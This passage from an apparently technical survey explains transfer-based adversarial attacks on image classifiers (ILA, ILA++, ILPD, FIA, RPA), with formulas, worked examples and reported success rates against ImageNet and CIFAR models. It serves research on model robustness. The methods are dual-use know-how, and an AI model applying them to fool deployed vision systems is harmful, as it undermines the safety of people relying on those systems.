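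ILA used TAP's own output as its guide in this experiment, so the result shows that replacing the second half of a TAP run with ILA helps. Huang and colleagues present it as ILA outperforming TAP, but the CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that ILA can do so without TAP's help. The ImageNet figures also come from the best-performing layer, which the researchers identified by testing on the victim models, something an attacker following the usual rules could not do.

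A separate team later tested ILA on a broader set of networks. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, used a ResNet-50 surrogate and ten convolutional victims. They report success rates, so higher numbers now mean a stronger attack:

| Budget | I-FGSM, average | ILA, average | I-FGSM on Inception-v3 | ILA on Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
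| 16/255 | 48.4 | 87.5 | 30.9 | 73.1 |
| 8/255 | 27.5 | 60.0 | 15.4 | 38.6 |
| 4/255 | 11.7 | 27.3 | 6.7 | 13.5 |

Adding ILA's second stage helped at least as much as doubling the perturbation budget. ILA at 4/255 does about as well on average as I-FGSM at 8/255, and ILA at 8/255 does better than I-FGSM at 16/255. The second stage improved the attack on all ten victims, including Inception-v3, whose design differs considerably from ResNet-50's.

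The size of the gain depends on the set-up. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, also with ResNet-50 and a budget of 16/255, ILA fooled VGG-16 about 69% of the time, whereas Guo and colleagues had measured 93.6% on the similar VGG-19. Different layers, baselines or test images could all contribute to the gap.

### Adding data augmentation

DI²-FGSM improves transfer by varying the image during the attack, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. *ILA-DA* (Yan, Cheung and Yeung, 2023) applies the same idea to ILA. It adds three kinds of augmentation: an automated way of choosing effective image transformations, a "reverse adversarial update", and an interpolation between attacks.

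ILA-DA achieved an average success rate of 84.5% on nine undefended ImageNet models, which Yan and colleagues report was 19.5% better than ILA and 4.7% better than the best earlier attack. It also beat existing attacks on defended models, and combining it with more advanced attacks brought further gains. The 84.5% is not directly comparable with the 87.5% that Guo and colleagues measured for plain ILA, because the two averages cover different target models and Guo and colleagues' own results for ILA range from 27% to 87% depending on the budget. Yan and colleagues' own comparison with ILA is more informative, and it suggests that using a fixed guide and a single clean image had left considerable room for improvement.

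The surrogate still limits what augmentation can achieve. *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2023) combined ILA-DA with another method for improving transfer and raised its success rate by more than 18% on average, using VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 as surrogates. According to the paper, ILA-DA was not run directly on transformers because it needs a feature map from a chosen layer. The method would need adapting, but the principle still applies because a transformer's patch vectors are also hidden features.

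### The best transfer direction

ILA can only be as good as its guide, so Huang and colleagues defined what an ideal guide would be. Take a large set of different networks and find the image x*, within the perturbation budget, that fools as many of them as possible. The best transfer direction is the direction from the clean image to x*:

(x* − x) / ‖x* − x‖

This direction may not be unique, because several images may fool the same number of networks. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large set of networks. Huang and colleagues estimated it with a "multi-fool" perturbation, designed to fool all four of their CIFAR-10 networks at once.

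They passed the I-FGSM image and the multi-fool image through ResNet18 and measured the angle between the two feature discrepancies at each layer. The angle shrank with depth, so the I-FGSM direction matched the multi-fool direction poorly in the early layers and much better in the late ones. The test's design may explain part of this, because ResNet18 was one of the four networks that the multi-fool image had to fool, so both images were pushing its later features away from the same correct class.

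Huang and colleagues then ran ILA with the multi-fool discrepancy as its guide, and victim accuracy fell substantially further than with the I-FGSM guide. The improvement was largest at early layers, where the two directions had differed most, and small at late layers, where they had been nearly the same. This pattern supports the idea that a poor guide limits ILA at early layers.

The experiment is useful for diagnosis but not as a practical attack, because an attacker would need access to the victim networks to make the guide. The multi-fool perturbation came from the same four networks on which Huang and colleagues measured success, so some improvement was to be expected. The more informative result is that early layers gained more than late ones, which means that knowledge of the victims did not help equally at every layer.

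Even with a better guide, ILA drifts away from it. Li and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 surrogate and a guide from ten steps of I-FGSM. The cosine between ILA's final discrepancy and the guide was about 0.90, close to that of the (6, 0) candidate in the two-feature example. They then measured the loss that feature discrepancies of many lengths and angles caused in a second VGG-19. Among discrepancies with about the same projection onto the guide, those at a larger angle to it caused less loss. Some discrepancies that pointed exactly along the guide caused more loss than ILA's, even though they were shorter.

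This contradicts the assumption behind the projection loss that a longer discrepancy makes up for a change in its direction. Two features of the test weaken the contradiction. The second VGG-19 shared the surrogate's feature extractor, so the test left out any difference between the networks' hidden features. There may also be no image within the pixel budget whose discrepancy points exactly along the guide, and ILA may have drifted from that direction because it was the only way to make the discrepancy larger.

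## Finding a better direction: regression and perturbation decay

ILA takes its guide from only the last image of the baseline attack. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, found that a late image can be a poor choice. They ran I-FGSM for different numbers of steps on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and gave each result to ILA as a guide. They tested transfer in both directions between VGG-19 and a wide ResNet. Longer runs of I-FGSM transferred better without ILA, but the best guides for ILA came after about ten steps, and its success rate fell steadily as runs grew longer beyond that.

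They attribute this to early images overfitting the surrogate less. If so, the baseline attack's path contains useful directions that its end point has partly lost. Their attack, ILA++, combines the discrepancies from every step into one guide.

### Fitting a linear map to the attack's path

At each step t of the baseline attack, the attacker records two things: the feature discrepancy dₜ = h(xₜ) − h(x) and the surrogate's classification loss lₜ. The attacker then looks for a vector w whose dot product with each discrepancy predicts the loss at that step. Ridge regression finds w by minimising

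Σₜ (w · dₜ − lₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises a long w, with λ setting the balance. The penalty on length is needed because ten steps give only 11 records, counting the clean image, while a hidden layer can have hundreds of thousands of activations. Without this penalty, infinitely many vectors would usually fit the records perfectly.

To solve the problem, stack the discrepancies as the rows of a matrix H and the losses in a vector r. The quantity to minimise becomes ‖Hw − r‖² + λ‖w‖², and its gradient with respect to w is 2Hᵀ(Hw − r) + 2λw. Setting the gradient to zero gives

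(HᵀH + λI) w = Hᵀr, and so w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀr

where I is the identity matrix. From here the attack continues as ILA does, with w in place of v. In effect, the attacker has replaced the classifier g with a linear function that imitates it along the baseline attack's path.

The matrix HᵀH has a row and a column for every activation. The ResNet-50 layer that Guo and colleagues used when they extended the method in 2022 has about 200,000 activations, so the matrix has about 40 billion entries. The Woodbury identity, a standard result in linear algebra, gives the same w by inverting a matrix with one row and one column per record, which here is 11 by 11.

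Heavy regularisation removes even that inverse. When λ is much larger than anything in HᵀH, the matrix HᵀH + λI is almost exactly λI, and w is almost exactly Hᵀr/λ. Dividing by λ changes only the length, which has no effect on the attack's steps, so the guide is simply

Hᵀr = l₀d₀ + l₁d₁ + … + lₚdₚ

This is the sum of all the discrepancies, each weighted by the loss it caused. The first term is zero because the clean image has no discrepancy. If the baseline attack took only one step, the sum is l₁d₁, which points in the same direction as d₁, the guide that ILA would use. ILA after a one-step baseline is therefore a special case of ILA++.

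Suppose a layer has two features and the baseline attack takes two steps. The first produces the discrepancy (1, 2) with a loss of 1, and the second produces (3, 1) with a loss of 2. ILA would use (3, 1). ILA++ uses 1·(1, 2) + 2·(3, 1) = (7, 4), which keeps some of the first step's emphasis on the second feature. This can change which image scores higher. For two candidates with discrepancies of equal length, (5, 0) and (3, 4), ILA gives scores of 15 and 13, while ILA++ gives 35 and 37.

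Reducing the regularisation changes the guide's direction. At λ = 10, the full formula gives a vector in the direction (17, 9), close to (7, 4). At λ = 0, it gives (3, 1), which happens to be ILA's guide in this example.

On CIFAR-100, with VGG-19 as the surrogate and four victims, Li and colleagues got their best average success rate, 79.55%, with λ = 10. Letting λ go to infinity gave 79.38%, and small values did badly even on the surrogate. They adopted the infinite limit, which made ILA++ about as fast as ILA, with each taking 2.34 seconds to make 100 images on a GPU. Guo and colleagues mostly computed the full formula but set λ to ten billion. The discrepancies in their experiments had lengths of around 2,000, so their squares were only in the millions and HᵀH had little effect compared with λ. So in practice, ILA++'s direction is close to a weighted sum of the baseline's discrepancies,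 and the regression mainly serves to justify the weights.

The 2020 version also scales each recorded discrepancy to length 1 before the fit, because the lengths ranged from almost zero to more than 100. The scaling gives the early steps more weight in the guide, but it raised the success rate of the wide ResNet's images on VGG-19 only from 85.27% to 85.53%.

### How much the new guide adds

Guo and colleagues reached an average success rate of 63.38% with ILA++ on the ten ImageNet victims at 8/255, compared with 60.02% for ILA and 27.46% for I-FGSM alone. ILA++ beat ILA on all ten victims, by between 2.4 and 4.0 percentage points. So ILA's original idea accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement over I-FGSM, and the better guide accounts for the rest. At 16/255, ILA already reached 87.45%, and ILA++ added only 1.1 points.

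They also tried two other ways of fitting the linear map. Support vector regression, which ignores prediction errors below a threshold, did slightly better than ridge regression at 8/255, with 64.01%. ElasticNet did much worse, with 50.07%. It adds a penalty that sets many entries of w to zero, so the guide covers fewer features. Making this penalty 20 times stronger lowered the average to 31.97%, although the images still fooled the surrogate 98% of the time.

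Eleven records provide little to learn from, especially since the later steps of I-FGSM produce nearly identical perturbations. Guo and colleagues therefore ran the baseline ten times from different random starting points and pooled the records. With support vector regression, this raised the average from 64.01% to 66.14%. Switching to a stronger baseline helped more. LinBP, which treats the activation functions in the surrogate's later layers as linear when it computes gradients, reached 52.74% by itself. Ten runs of LinBP followed by ridge regression reached 72.16%, but required ten baseline attacks per image.

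The baseline that transfers better is not always the better guide. In the 2020 ImageNet tests, with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255), MI-FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM (34.85% against 25.25%), but I-FGSM was the better guide for ILA++ (60.42% against 57.54%). Huang and colleagues had seen the same reversal with ILA on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suggest that momentum helps by reducing overfitting, and that this benefit fades once the attack uses only the direction. TAP was the best of the four baselines both on its own (42.88%) and as a guide (64.21%).

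ILA++ can also add little to a stronger baseline. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, retested the method with ten surrogates at 8/255 and reported the victims' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Starting from I-FGSM, ILA++ lowered the average from 91.58% to 79.85%, compared with 82.10% for ILA. A combination of momentum and several random changes to the image left the victims with 42.42% accuracy on its own, and adding ILA++ lowered this only to 41.50%. Varying the image seems to correct most of what ILA++ corrects in I-FGSM.

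### Testing size and direction separately

ILA++ keeps ILA's joint reward for size and alignment. Guo and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether an attack needs both.

In the first, they divided the new discrepancy by its own length, so that the objective depended only on its angle to the guide. In the second, they kept the reward for length but replaced the guide with one that did not come from an attack. They made such guides either by adding Gaussian noise to the image several times and fitting the regression to the results, or by adding the noise directly to the hidden features. The table shows average success rates (%) on the ten victims, with ridge regression used throughout.

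| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 11.70 | 27.46 | 48.35 |
| ILA++ | 30.59 | 63.38 | 88.57 |
| ILA++ without the reward for size | 14.38 | 25.66 | 31.48 |
| Guide from noisy images | 6.75 | 21.25 | 51.14 |
| Guide from noisy features | 4.15 | 12.26 | 34.97 |

Removing the reward for size weakened the attack by 38 points at 8/255, leaving it slightly weaker than plain I-FGSM. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 then added only 6 points, compared with 25 for ILA++, as expected if nothing in the objective rewards using the larger budget. The fitting step in this experiment also used discrepancies scaled to length 1, but this is unlikely to explain the loss, since the same scaling slightly improved results in the 2020 tests.

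With noise-based guides, the attack still moved the features a long way. At 8/255, the discrepancies averaged 2077.92 in length, compared with 1921.30 for I-FGSM, but the images fooled the victim models at most 21.25% of the time. Objectives based only on distance can likewise move the features far without fooling the victim models often.

The noise-based guides still had some use. At 16/255, the guide from noisy images did slightly better than I-FGSM, and even at 8/255 it fooled the surrogate 90.94% of the time. This guide may not be fully random, because the regression weights each noisy copy by its loss and image noise changes the features in a systematic way. Guo and colleagues note that noise added directly to the features may point towards features that no real image produces, which would explain why those guides did worse. With a large budget, size can partly make up for a poor direction,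 but neither noise-based guide came close to ILA++ at any budget, so the attack needs both size and direction.

### Shrinking the perturbation before the classifier sees it

ILA++ improves the guide but still lets the attack drift from it, as Li and colleagues had found with ILA in their 2023 paper on perturbation decay. Lengthening the discrepancy only along the guide would prevent this drift, but a two-stage attack fixes its guide before the attacker knows how far the features can move in that direction within the pixel budget.

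Their alternative, Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay (ILPD), has a single stage and no separate guide. At every step, the attacker computes the feature discrepancy of the current image, divides it by a number γ greater than 1, and adds the result to the clean features. The classifier g receives these weakened features, and the attack maximises the ordinary classification loss:

maximise L( g( h(x) + (h(x′) − h(x))/γ ), y )

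The input to g is also a weighted average of the perturbed and clean features, with weights 1/γ and 1 − 1/γ. If the clean features are (4, 1), the perturbed ones are (9, −4) and γ is 5, the input is (5, 0). When γ = 1, the perturbation is not weakened, and the attack is I-FGSM.

The division makes the attack harder during optimisation. Suppose the classifier makes a mistake once the features have moved 2 units in some harmful direction. An ordinary attack fools the surrogate by moving them 2 units. With γ = 5, the attack has to move them 10 units, because the classifier receives only a fifth of the change. When the attacker sends the finished image to a victim, the division no longer applies, and the victim's features undergo the full change.

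Li and colleagues use the shrunken discrepancy as the guide. The full discrepancy is always γ times as long and points in the same direction, so it cannot drift away from the guide. This is partly true by definition, since the guide moves whenever the discrepancy does. The method also relies on the claims that the shrunken discrepancy is itself harmful, which the loss measures at every step, and that enlarging it makes it more harmful. Enlarging it is not certain to have this effect in a non-linear network, and they warn that the effect becomes less reliable when γ is far above 10.

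The method also does not guarantee a larger discrepancy than ILA's. In the simplified CIFAR-10 test used to measure the drift, ILPD produced smaller discrepancies than ILA but raised the victim's loss from 4.08 to 4.54. Its advantage there came from a better direction, even though the formula appears designed to increase the discrepancy's size.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

Li and colleagues also explain ILPD through the gradients of the surrogate and the victim, which point in increasingly different directions as I-FGSM proceeds. By the chain rule, the surrogate's gradient at the pixels combines how the pixels affect the features, through h, with how the features affect the loss, through g. ILPD computes the first part at the current perturbed image, as I-FGSM does, but computes the second at the weakened features, where the surrogate's prediction is less wrong. An unfinished attack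 has usually fooled the victim less than the surrogate, so the surrogate's prediction there should be closer to the victim's.

The direction of the gradient at the logits depends only on how the network divides the probability not given to the true class among the wrong classes. Late in an I-FGSM run, the surrogate may give nearly all of it to one wrong class, and the gradient then mostly pushes towards that class. A victim model that still gives the true class considerable probability may spread the rest over several other classes. Weakening the features keeps the surrogate from concentrating so much probability on the one wrong class it favours.

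To test this explanation, Li and colleagues compared ILPD with I-FGSM on ten surrogate–victim pairs of VGG-19 networks. The two networks' gradients stayed better aligned under ILPD, especially after the first 20 steps, as did their predicted probabilities and patterns of active neurons. After 100 steps, ILPD's success rate was 4.00 points higher. Its lead was about 12 points (83.52% to 71.18%) on a VGG-19 victim in their main CIFAR-10 comparison, where the attacks took larger steps. The alignment test supports the proposed mechanism, but it covered only one architecture and cannot show how much of the gain on other networks comes from that mechanism.

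As γ grows, ILPD's weakened features approach the clean ones, and the gradient through g approaches its value at the clean image. In the limit, ILPD becomes ILA with that gradient as its fixed guide. ILPD therefore lies between I-FGSM, which takes the gradient at the fully perturbed features, and attacks such as ILA and ILA++, which approximately take it at the clean ones. A moderate γ lets the direction adapt during the attack without fully following the surrogate's errors.

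Every γ above 1 that the researchers tried beat the baseline. The best value on CIFAR-10 was about 3.3. On ImageNet it was 10, the largest they tested, so a larger value might have done better.

### Results for ILPD

The ImageNet comparison used a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 8/255 and 13 victims, including a different ResNet-50, four vision transformers and other recent designs. The table shows success rates in per cent for six victims and the average over all 13. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers.

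| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt | ViT | Swin | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 38.20 | 44.98 | 22.14 | 9.68 | 4.42 | 5.16 | 22.36 |
| NAA | 74.14 | 82.96 | 57.40 | 19.86 | 9.92 | 11.56 | 46.36 |
| DI²-FGSM | 74.24 | 83.50 | 50.84 | 29.76 | 12.82 | 13.92 | 46.88 |
| ILA++ | 75.28 | 78.48 | 50.98 | 30.28 | 13.76 | 16.50 | 46.99 |
| ILPD | 83.96 | 88.10 | 64.70 | 44.54 | 20.42 | 26.88 | 57.06 |

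ILPD had the highest success rate on every one of the 13 victims and beat ILA++ by 10 points on average. The ILA++ average is lower than the 63.38% that Guo and colleagues measured, mainly because this set includes victims much harder to fool with examples made on a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, at 4/255, ILPD's lead was smaller, with 62.82% against 58.94% for ILA++.

DI²-FGSM, which only varies the input and has no hidden-layer objective, did as well as ILA++ and slightly better than NAA. Li and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the clean image at each step of ILPD, because their versions of ILA++ and NAA used random transformations. This makes the comparison with those two attacks fairer, but it means the 35-point gain over I-FGSM reflects both the noise and the decay. The two kinds of method also work well together, with ILPD and DI²-FGSM combined reaching an average of 63.23%.

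Li and colleagues tuned γ for ILPD but ran the competing attacks with their published settings, which could have favoured ILPD. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole lead, however, because ILPD with γ fixed at 10 also beat ILA++ and NAA on four non-convolutional surrogates, even though the researchers reported each competitor's results at its best layer. ILPD was also less sensitive to the choice of layer than ILA++ and NAA.

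ILPD's advantage was less consistent across four victim models designed to resist attacks. Its average success rate was 24.66%, compared with 20.53% for NAA and 10.56% for I-FGSM, but most of its lead over NAA came from a single EfficientNet, which it fooled 50.02% of the time. On a robust ResNet-50, its success rate was 11.42%, only 2.3 points higher than I-FGSM's.

Wang and colleagues, a separate team, have since found strong results for ILPD on ordinary networks. Their 2026 benchmark lists it among the better attacks that change the objective. At 16/255, it fooled VGG-16 87.4% of the time and ViT 44.6% of the time, both about 30 points more than MI-FGSM, the attack they used as the base for most of the methods.

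## Weighting features by their importance to the correct class

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) takes its direction from the clean image, by estimating how strongly each hidden feature supports the correct class, whereas ILA and ILA++ take theirs from an attack that has already run. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) proposed FIA in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* as an improvement on NRDM and the Feature Disruptive Attack. They argue that a classifier learns features of the object along with "noisy" features that help it on its training data but differ from network to network. An attack that disturbs all features equally wastes much of its budget on the noisy ones.

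The gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to a hidden feature is an obvious measure of how much that feature supports the class. Its sign indicates whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the logit. But when Wang and colleagues plotted these gradients at conv3.3 of VGG-16, the maps were noisy, with large values where there was no object. They suspected that much of this pattern came from VGG-16 rather than the photograph.

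### The aggregate gradient

FIA therefore computes the gradient on many damaged copies of the image and adds up the results. For each copy, a random mask Mₙ sets every pixel value to zero with probability p and leaves the others alone. With l for the logit of the correct class, the importance weights are

w = (1/C) · Σₙ ∂l(x ⊙ Mₙ) / ∂h(x ⊙ Mₙ), for n = 1, …, N

where ⊙ multiplies element by element and C is the length of the summed vector, so that w has length 1. Wang and colleagues used N = 30 copies, with p = 0.3 against ordinary victims and p = 0.1 against adversarially trained ones.

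Here is an invented case with three features and three masked copies:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on copy 1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient on copy 2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Gradient on copy 3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Judging by copy 1 alone, feature 3 matters most. Its gradient changes sign on copy 2, however, and the average leaves it with almost no weight. (The example skips the division by C, which has no effect on the attack's steps.)

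The attack then minimises the weighted sum of the perturbed image's features:

L(x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ(x′)

If the clean features are (4, 1, 2), the sum is 0.9·4 − 0.5·1 + 0.1·2 = 3.3. The attack lowers the first feature and raises the second. Changing each by 2 units, to (2, 3, 2), reduces the sum to 0.5, whereas lowering the third feature by 2 units reduces it only to 3.1. In a layer whose activations cannot be negative, the first feature cannot fall below zero, but the objective does not limit how far the second can rise.

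Wang and colleagues minimise L using MI-FGSM, with ten steps of 1.6/255 and a budget of 16/255. They keep the weights fixed throughout, whereas some later attacks recompute them as the image changes.

If FIA used one gradient from the unmasked image, its first step would match that of an attack that lowers the correct logit directly, because the chain rule gives the same pixel gradient in both cases. FIA therefore differs from an ordinary attack on the logit by averaging gradients over masked copies of the image and keeping the resulting weights for all ten steps.

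### Results against ordinary and defended networks

The main experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with four networks as surrogates and seven ordinary networks as victims. The table gives the average success rate (%) on the six victims other than the surrogate. PIDIM combines DIM with a method that spreads any change beyond a pixel's budget to the surrounding pixels.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
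|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 36.7 | 46.6 | 64.6 | 84.4 |
| DIM | 49.2 | 57.3 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| PIDIM | 61.5 | 65.1 | 85.6 | 91.1 |
| NRDM | 43.9 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 74.2 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 32.7 | 53.4 | 66.0 | 78.8 |
| FIA | 74.0 | 73.7 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| FIA with PIDIM | 82.4 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 97.2 |

FIA outperforms the other single attacks with every surrogate, by the widest margin with Inception-v3. VGG-16 is the best surrogate for every attack in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger networks give the attack a bigger search space with more poor local optima.

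The two older feature-level attacks do badly here, partly because of the settings. Images made with NRDM on VGG-16 fooled Inception-v3 73.6% of the time when the attack took ten small steps, far less often than with the full-budget steps that Naseer and colleagues used.

Unlike the baselines, FIA also computes 30 gradients before its first step. The supplement to *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* corrects for this by giving the baselines 40 steps. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DIM's average rose to 60.6% and NRDM's to 49.6%, while MI-FGSM's fell to 34.8%. The two increases do not fit Wang and colleagues' claim that baselines tend to get worse with more steps because they overfit. FIA's average of 74.0% was still well above all three.

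A strong enough set of input transformations closed the gap with FIA. SI-NI-TI-DIM, which combines scaled, shifted and resized versions of the image with a modified form of momentum, averaged 76.7% from Inception-v3 without any hidden-layer objective. Adding FIA raised the average to 88.6%, so the two approaches evidently correct different weaknesses. FIA's lead over simpler attacks may also depend on the set-up, since it scored weakly in the later benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues.

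Against five adversarially trained models, FIA averaged 43.8% with Inception-v3 as the source model and 83.3% with VGG-16, compared with 15.9% and 59.8% for MI-FGSM. Adding input transformations helped less consistently against these models. With Inception-v3 as the source, adding PITIDIM, which is PIDIM with gradients smoothed over shifted images, raised FIA's average to 60.1%, but with VGG-16 it lowered the average to 74.1%. With Inception-ResNet-v2, PITIDIM averaged 53.8% alone and 53.9% combined with FIA, compared with 48.1% for FIA alone.

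FIA was less successful against defences that clean the image before classifying it. With Inception-v3 as the source model, it succeeded 15.4% of the time against the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, compared with 51.0% for SI-NI-TI-DIM and 68.1% for the two attacks combined.

### What the weights depend on

To isolate the effect of averaging, Wang and colleagues compared three objectives: plain feature distance, features weighted by the clean image's gradient, and features weighted by the aggregate gradient. The aggregate gradient performed best by a large margin in every case. This comparison is the most important of the ablations because the second objective has the fixed weights and the hidden layer and lacks only the masked copies.

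They also varied the mask probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and the number of copies from 5 to 40, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. More copies helped, with diminishing returns, and 30 gave most of the benefit. Masking half the pixels clearly weakened the attack, presumably because it left too little of the object's structure. The best probability was between 0.2 and 0.3 against ordinary victims and about 0.1 against adversarially trained ones. An attacker who cannot query the victim would not know which value to use, so the results on defended networks somewhat overstate the attack's strength.

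The success rate also depends on the type of damage. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim, it was 83.5% for random masks, 65.8% for Gaussian noise, 62.5% for a median filter, 60.2% for Gaussian smoothing and 59.8% for JPEG compression. The supplement gives no settings for the alternatives to random masks, and the comparison is fair only if each was reasonably tuned. A filter with fixed settings would also produce the same copy 30 times, so averaging would have no effect.

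### Do the weights pick out the object?

Wang and colleagues say FIA works because features of the object survive the masking, while features specific to the surrogate fluctuate and cancel out. Their plots at conv3.3 of VGG-16 fit this explanation, since the aggregate gradient is visibly cleaner than the raw one and more concentrated on the object.

The supplement shows Grad-CAM heat maps, which mark the image regions that contribute most to the correct class's score. The other attacks move the surrogate's map off the object but usually leave the victim's map on it. FIA mostly moves the victim's map off the object as well.

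Those heat maps are weak evidence about the cause. When a network stops recognising an object, its map for that object's class is often displaced, whichever attack was used. FIA fools the victim networks more often, so it could displace more maps for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would use only images on which both attacks succeeded. The maps also cover only a few randomly chosen photographs, and there is no score for how well they match the object.

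The explanation based on object features could be tested more directly. Many ImageNet photographs have a box drawn around the object, so one could measure how much of the weight falls inside the box, with and without averaging. One could also run FIA with only the weights inside the box, then with only those outside. If the attacks using background weights transferred equally well, object features could not be the explanation. The claim that different networks share the important features needs a separate test, such as checking whether averaging makes two networks' weight maps more alike.

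Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, give a reason for doubt. They computed FIA-style weights from copies of the image with random noise only in the high frequencies, which carry fine texture and edges. The copies looked almost unchanged. The resulting attack beat MI-FGSM on all seven victim models, and it improved as the noise covered more of the spectrum. Some of the gain over MI-FGSM may come from attacking a hidden layer, which MI-FGSM does not do.

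Luo and colleagues' interpretation is close to the opposite of FIA's. According to Wang and colleagues, a feature gets a high weight if it survives the damage, so noise in the fine texture should shift weight towards coarse structure. Luo and colleagues hold that such noise makes the weights emphasise texture and edges, which are the features it disturbs. Neither team measured which features received high weights. The averaging clearly helps the attack, but the reason is not yet known.

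### Masking patches instead of pixels

The Random Patch Attack (RPA) keeps FIA's objective but changes how the copies are made. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Deleting scattered pixels therefore leaves enough information in the surrounding pixels to recover most local detail, including detail that only the surrogate uses. It also adds pixel-level noise.

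RPA uses 60 copies of the image, twice as many as FIA. It divides each copy into square patches with sides of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, alternating between the sizes from copy to copy. It picks patches at random, with a probability of 0.3 when attacking ordinary models, and multiplies their pixel values by random numbers between 0 and 1. This dims the pixels, whereas FIA turns them black.

Against five ordinary victim models, attack images made on Inception-v3 had an average success rate of 77.2% with RPA and 73.7% with FIA. The averages were 90.7% and 86.3% for images made on ResNet-152, and 96.6% and 94.9% for those made on VGG-16. These gains could come from the patches, the dimming or the extra copies. A separate test on Inception-ResNet-v2 added the patch sizes one at a time, and using all four worked best, which suggests that patch size accounts for at least some of the improvement.

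Luo and colleagues reran both attacks with 30 copies each. On four ordinary victim models, RPA still beat FIA by 3.2 points with Inception-v3 as the source model, 4.4 with Inception-v4 and 1.3 with ResNet-152. With VGG-16 as the source, RPA scored 95.0% and FIA 95.2%, though neither attack had much room to improve at that level. The patches made more difference on five vision transformers, where RPA averaged 79.8% and FIA 69.9% with VGG-16 as the source.

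The same paper also includes Self-Mix, a transformation that masks nothing and instead mixes an image's frequency spectrum with a rotated copy of itself. With Inception-v3 as the source model, Self-Mix averaged 74.9% on the four ordinary victims, close to FIA's 76.8%. Combining it with blocks pasted in from photographs of other classes raised the average to 81.8%, slightly above RPA's 80.0%. Quite different ways of damaging the image therefore lead to similar results. On convolutional victims, the better methods differ by a few points, far less than their lead over MI-FGSM, which averaged 38.7%.

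*SMP-Attack* (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025) replaced the squares with irregular patches that follow the image's colours. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the supplement reports average results of 78.1% for FIA, 83.9% for RPA and 86.8% for the new attack over ten other convolutional networks, half of them adversarially trained. The last figure cannot be attributed to the irregular patches alone, because the new attack also uses a shallower layer for its first step. RPA took 6.11 seconds per image and FIA took 2.74, roughly the difference expected if RPA again used twice as many copies.

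### FIA and ILA as linear objectives

FIA minimises w · h(x′), and ILA maximises v · (h(x′) − h(x)). Since h(x) is constant, FIA is the same as ILA with −w as the guide. Both replace the classifier g with a linear function, and they differ only in where its coefficients come from.

ILA's guide records how far each feature moved in an earlier attack, whether or not the movement hurt classification. Suppose a baseline attack changed the features in the earlier example from (4, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 7). The guide is then (−1, 0, 5), so ILA puts five times as much weight on the third feature as on the first. ILA scores the discrepancy (−2, 2, 0) at 2 and (0, 0, 3) at 15, so it ranks the second higher. FIA ranks the first higher because it lowers FIA's weighted sum by 2.8, while the second raises it by 0.3. If the importance weights are right, ILA's higher-ranked discrepancy is a large change that barely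 affects the correct class.

However, FIA's weights don't reflect which features the attacker can move. A feature may be very important to the class but hardly respond to any change within the pixel budget. ILA's guide, by contrast, is a feature change that an image within the budget has already produced.

FIA and ILA also treat the wrong classes differently. FIA's weights come from the correct class's logit alone, and lowering that logit does not cause a misclassification if the other logits fall just as far. The baseline attack that produces ILA's guide usually maximises the classification loss, which grows as a wrong class's logit rises relative to the correct one, so the guide can include features that support a particular wrong class. These features help on the surrogate but may transfer poorly, because networks often assign different wrong labels.

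ILA++ falls between the two. Its regression estimates how changes in the features relate to the loss, much as FIA's gradients relate them to the logit. But ILA++ fits this regression to about ten images along one attack path, while FIA uses 30 gradients taken around the clean image, each with a value for every feature.

Liu, Wu and colleagues argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that existing feature-level attacks are essentially equivalent to perturbing the features in one step. For a linear objective with fixed coefficients, the gradient with respect to the features is indeed the same at every step, even though the pixel gradient keeps changing because h is non-linear.

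## Crediting the output to single neurons

FIA's importance weights are gradients, and a gradient describes only what happens close to the image where the attacker computes it. A network's output can depend heavily on a feature and still have a gradient of zero there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one input:

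f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0)

The function f(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based method gives x no credit, even though f would be 0 if x were 0.

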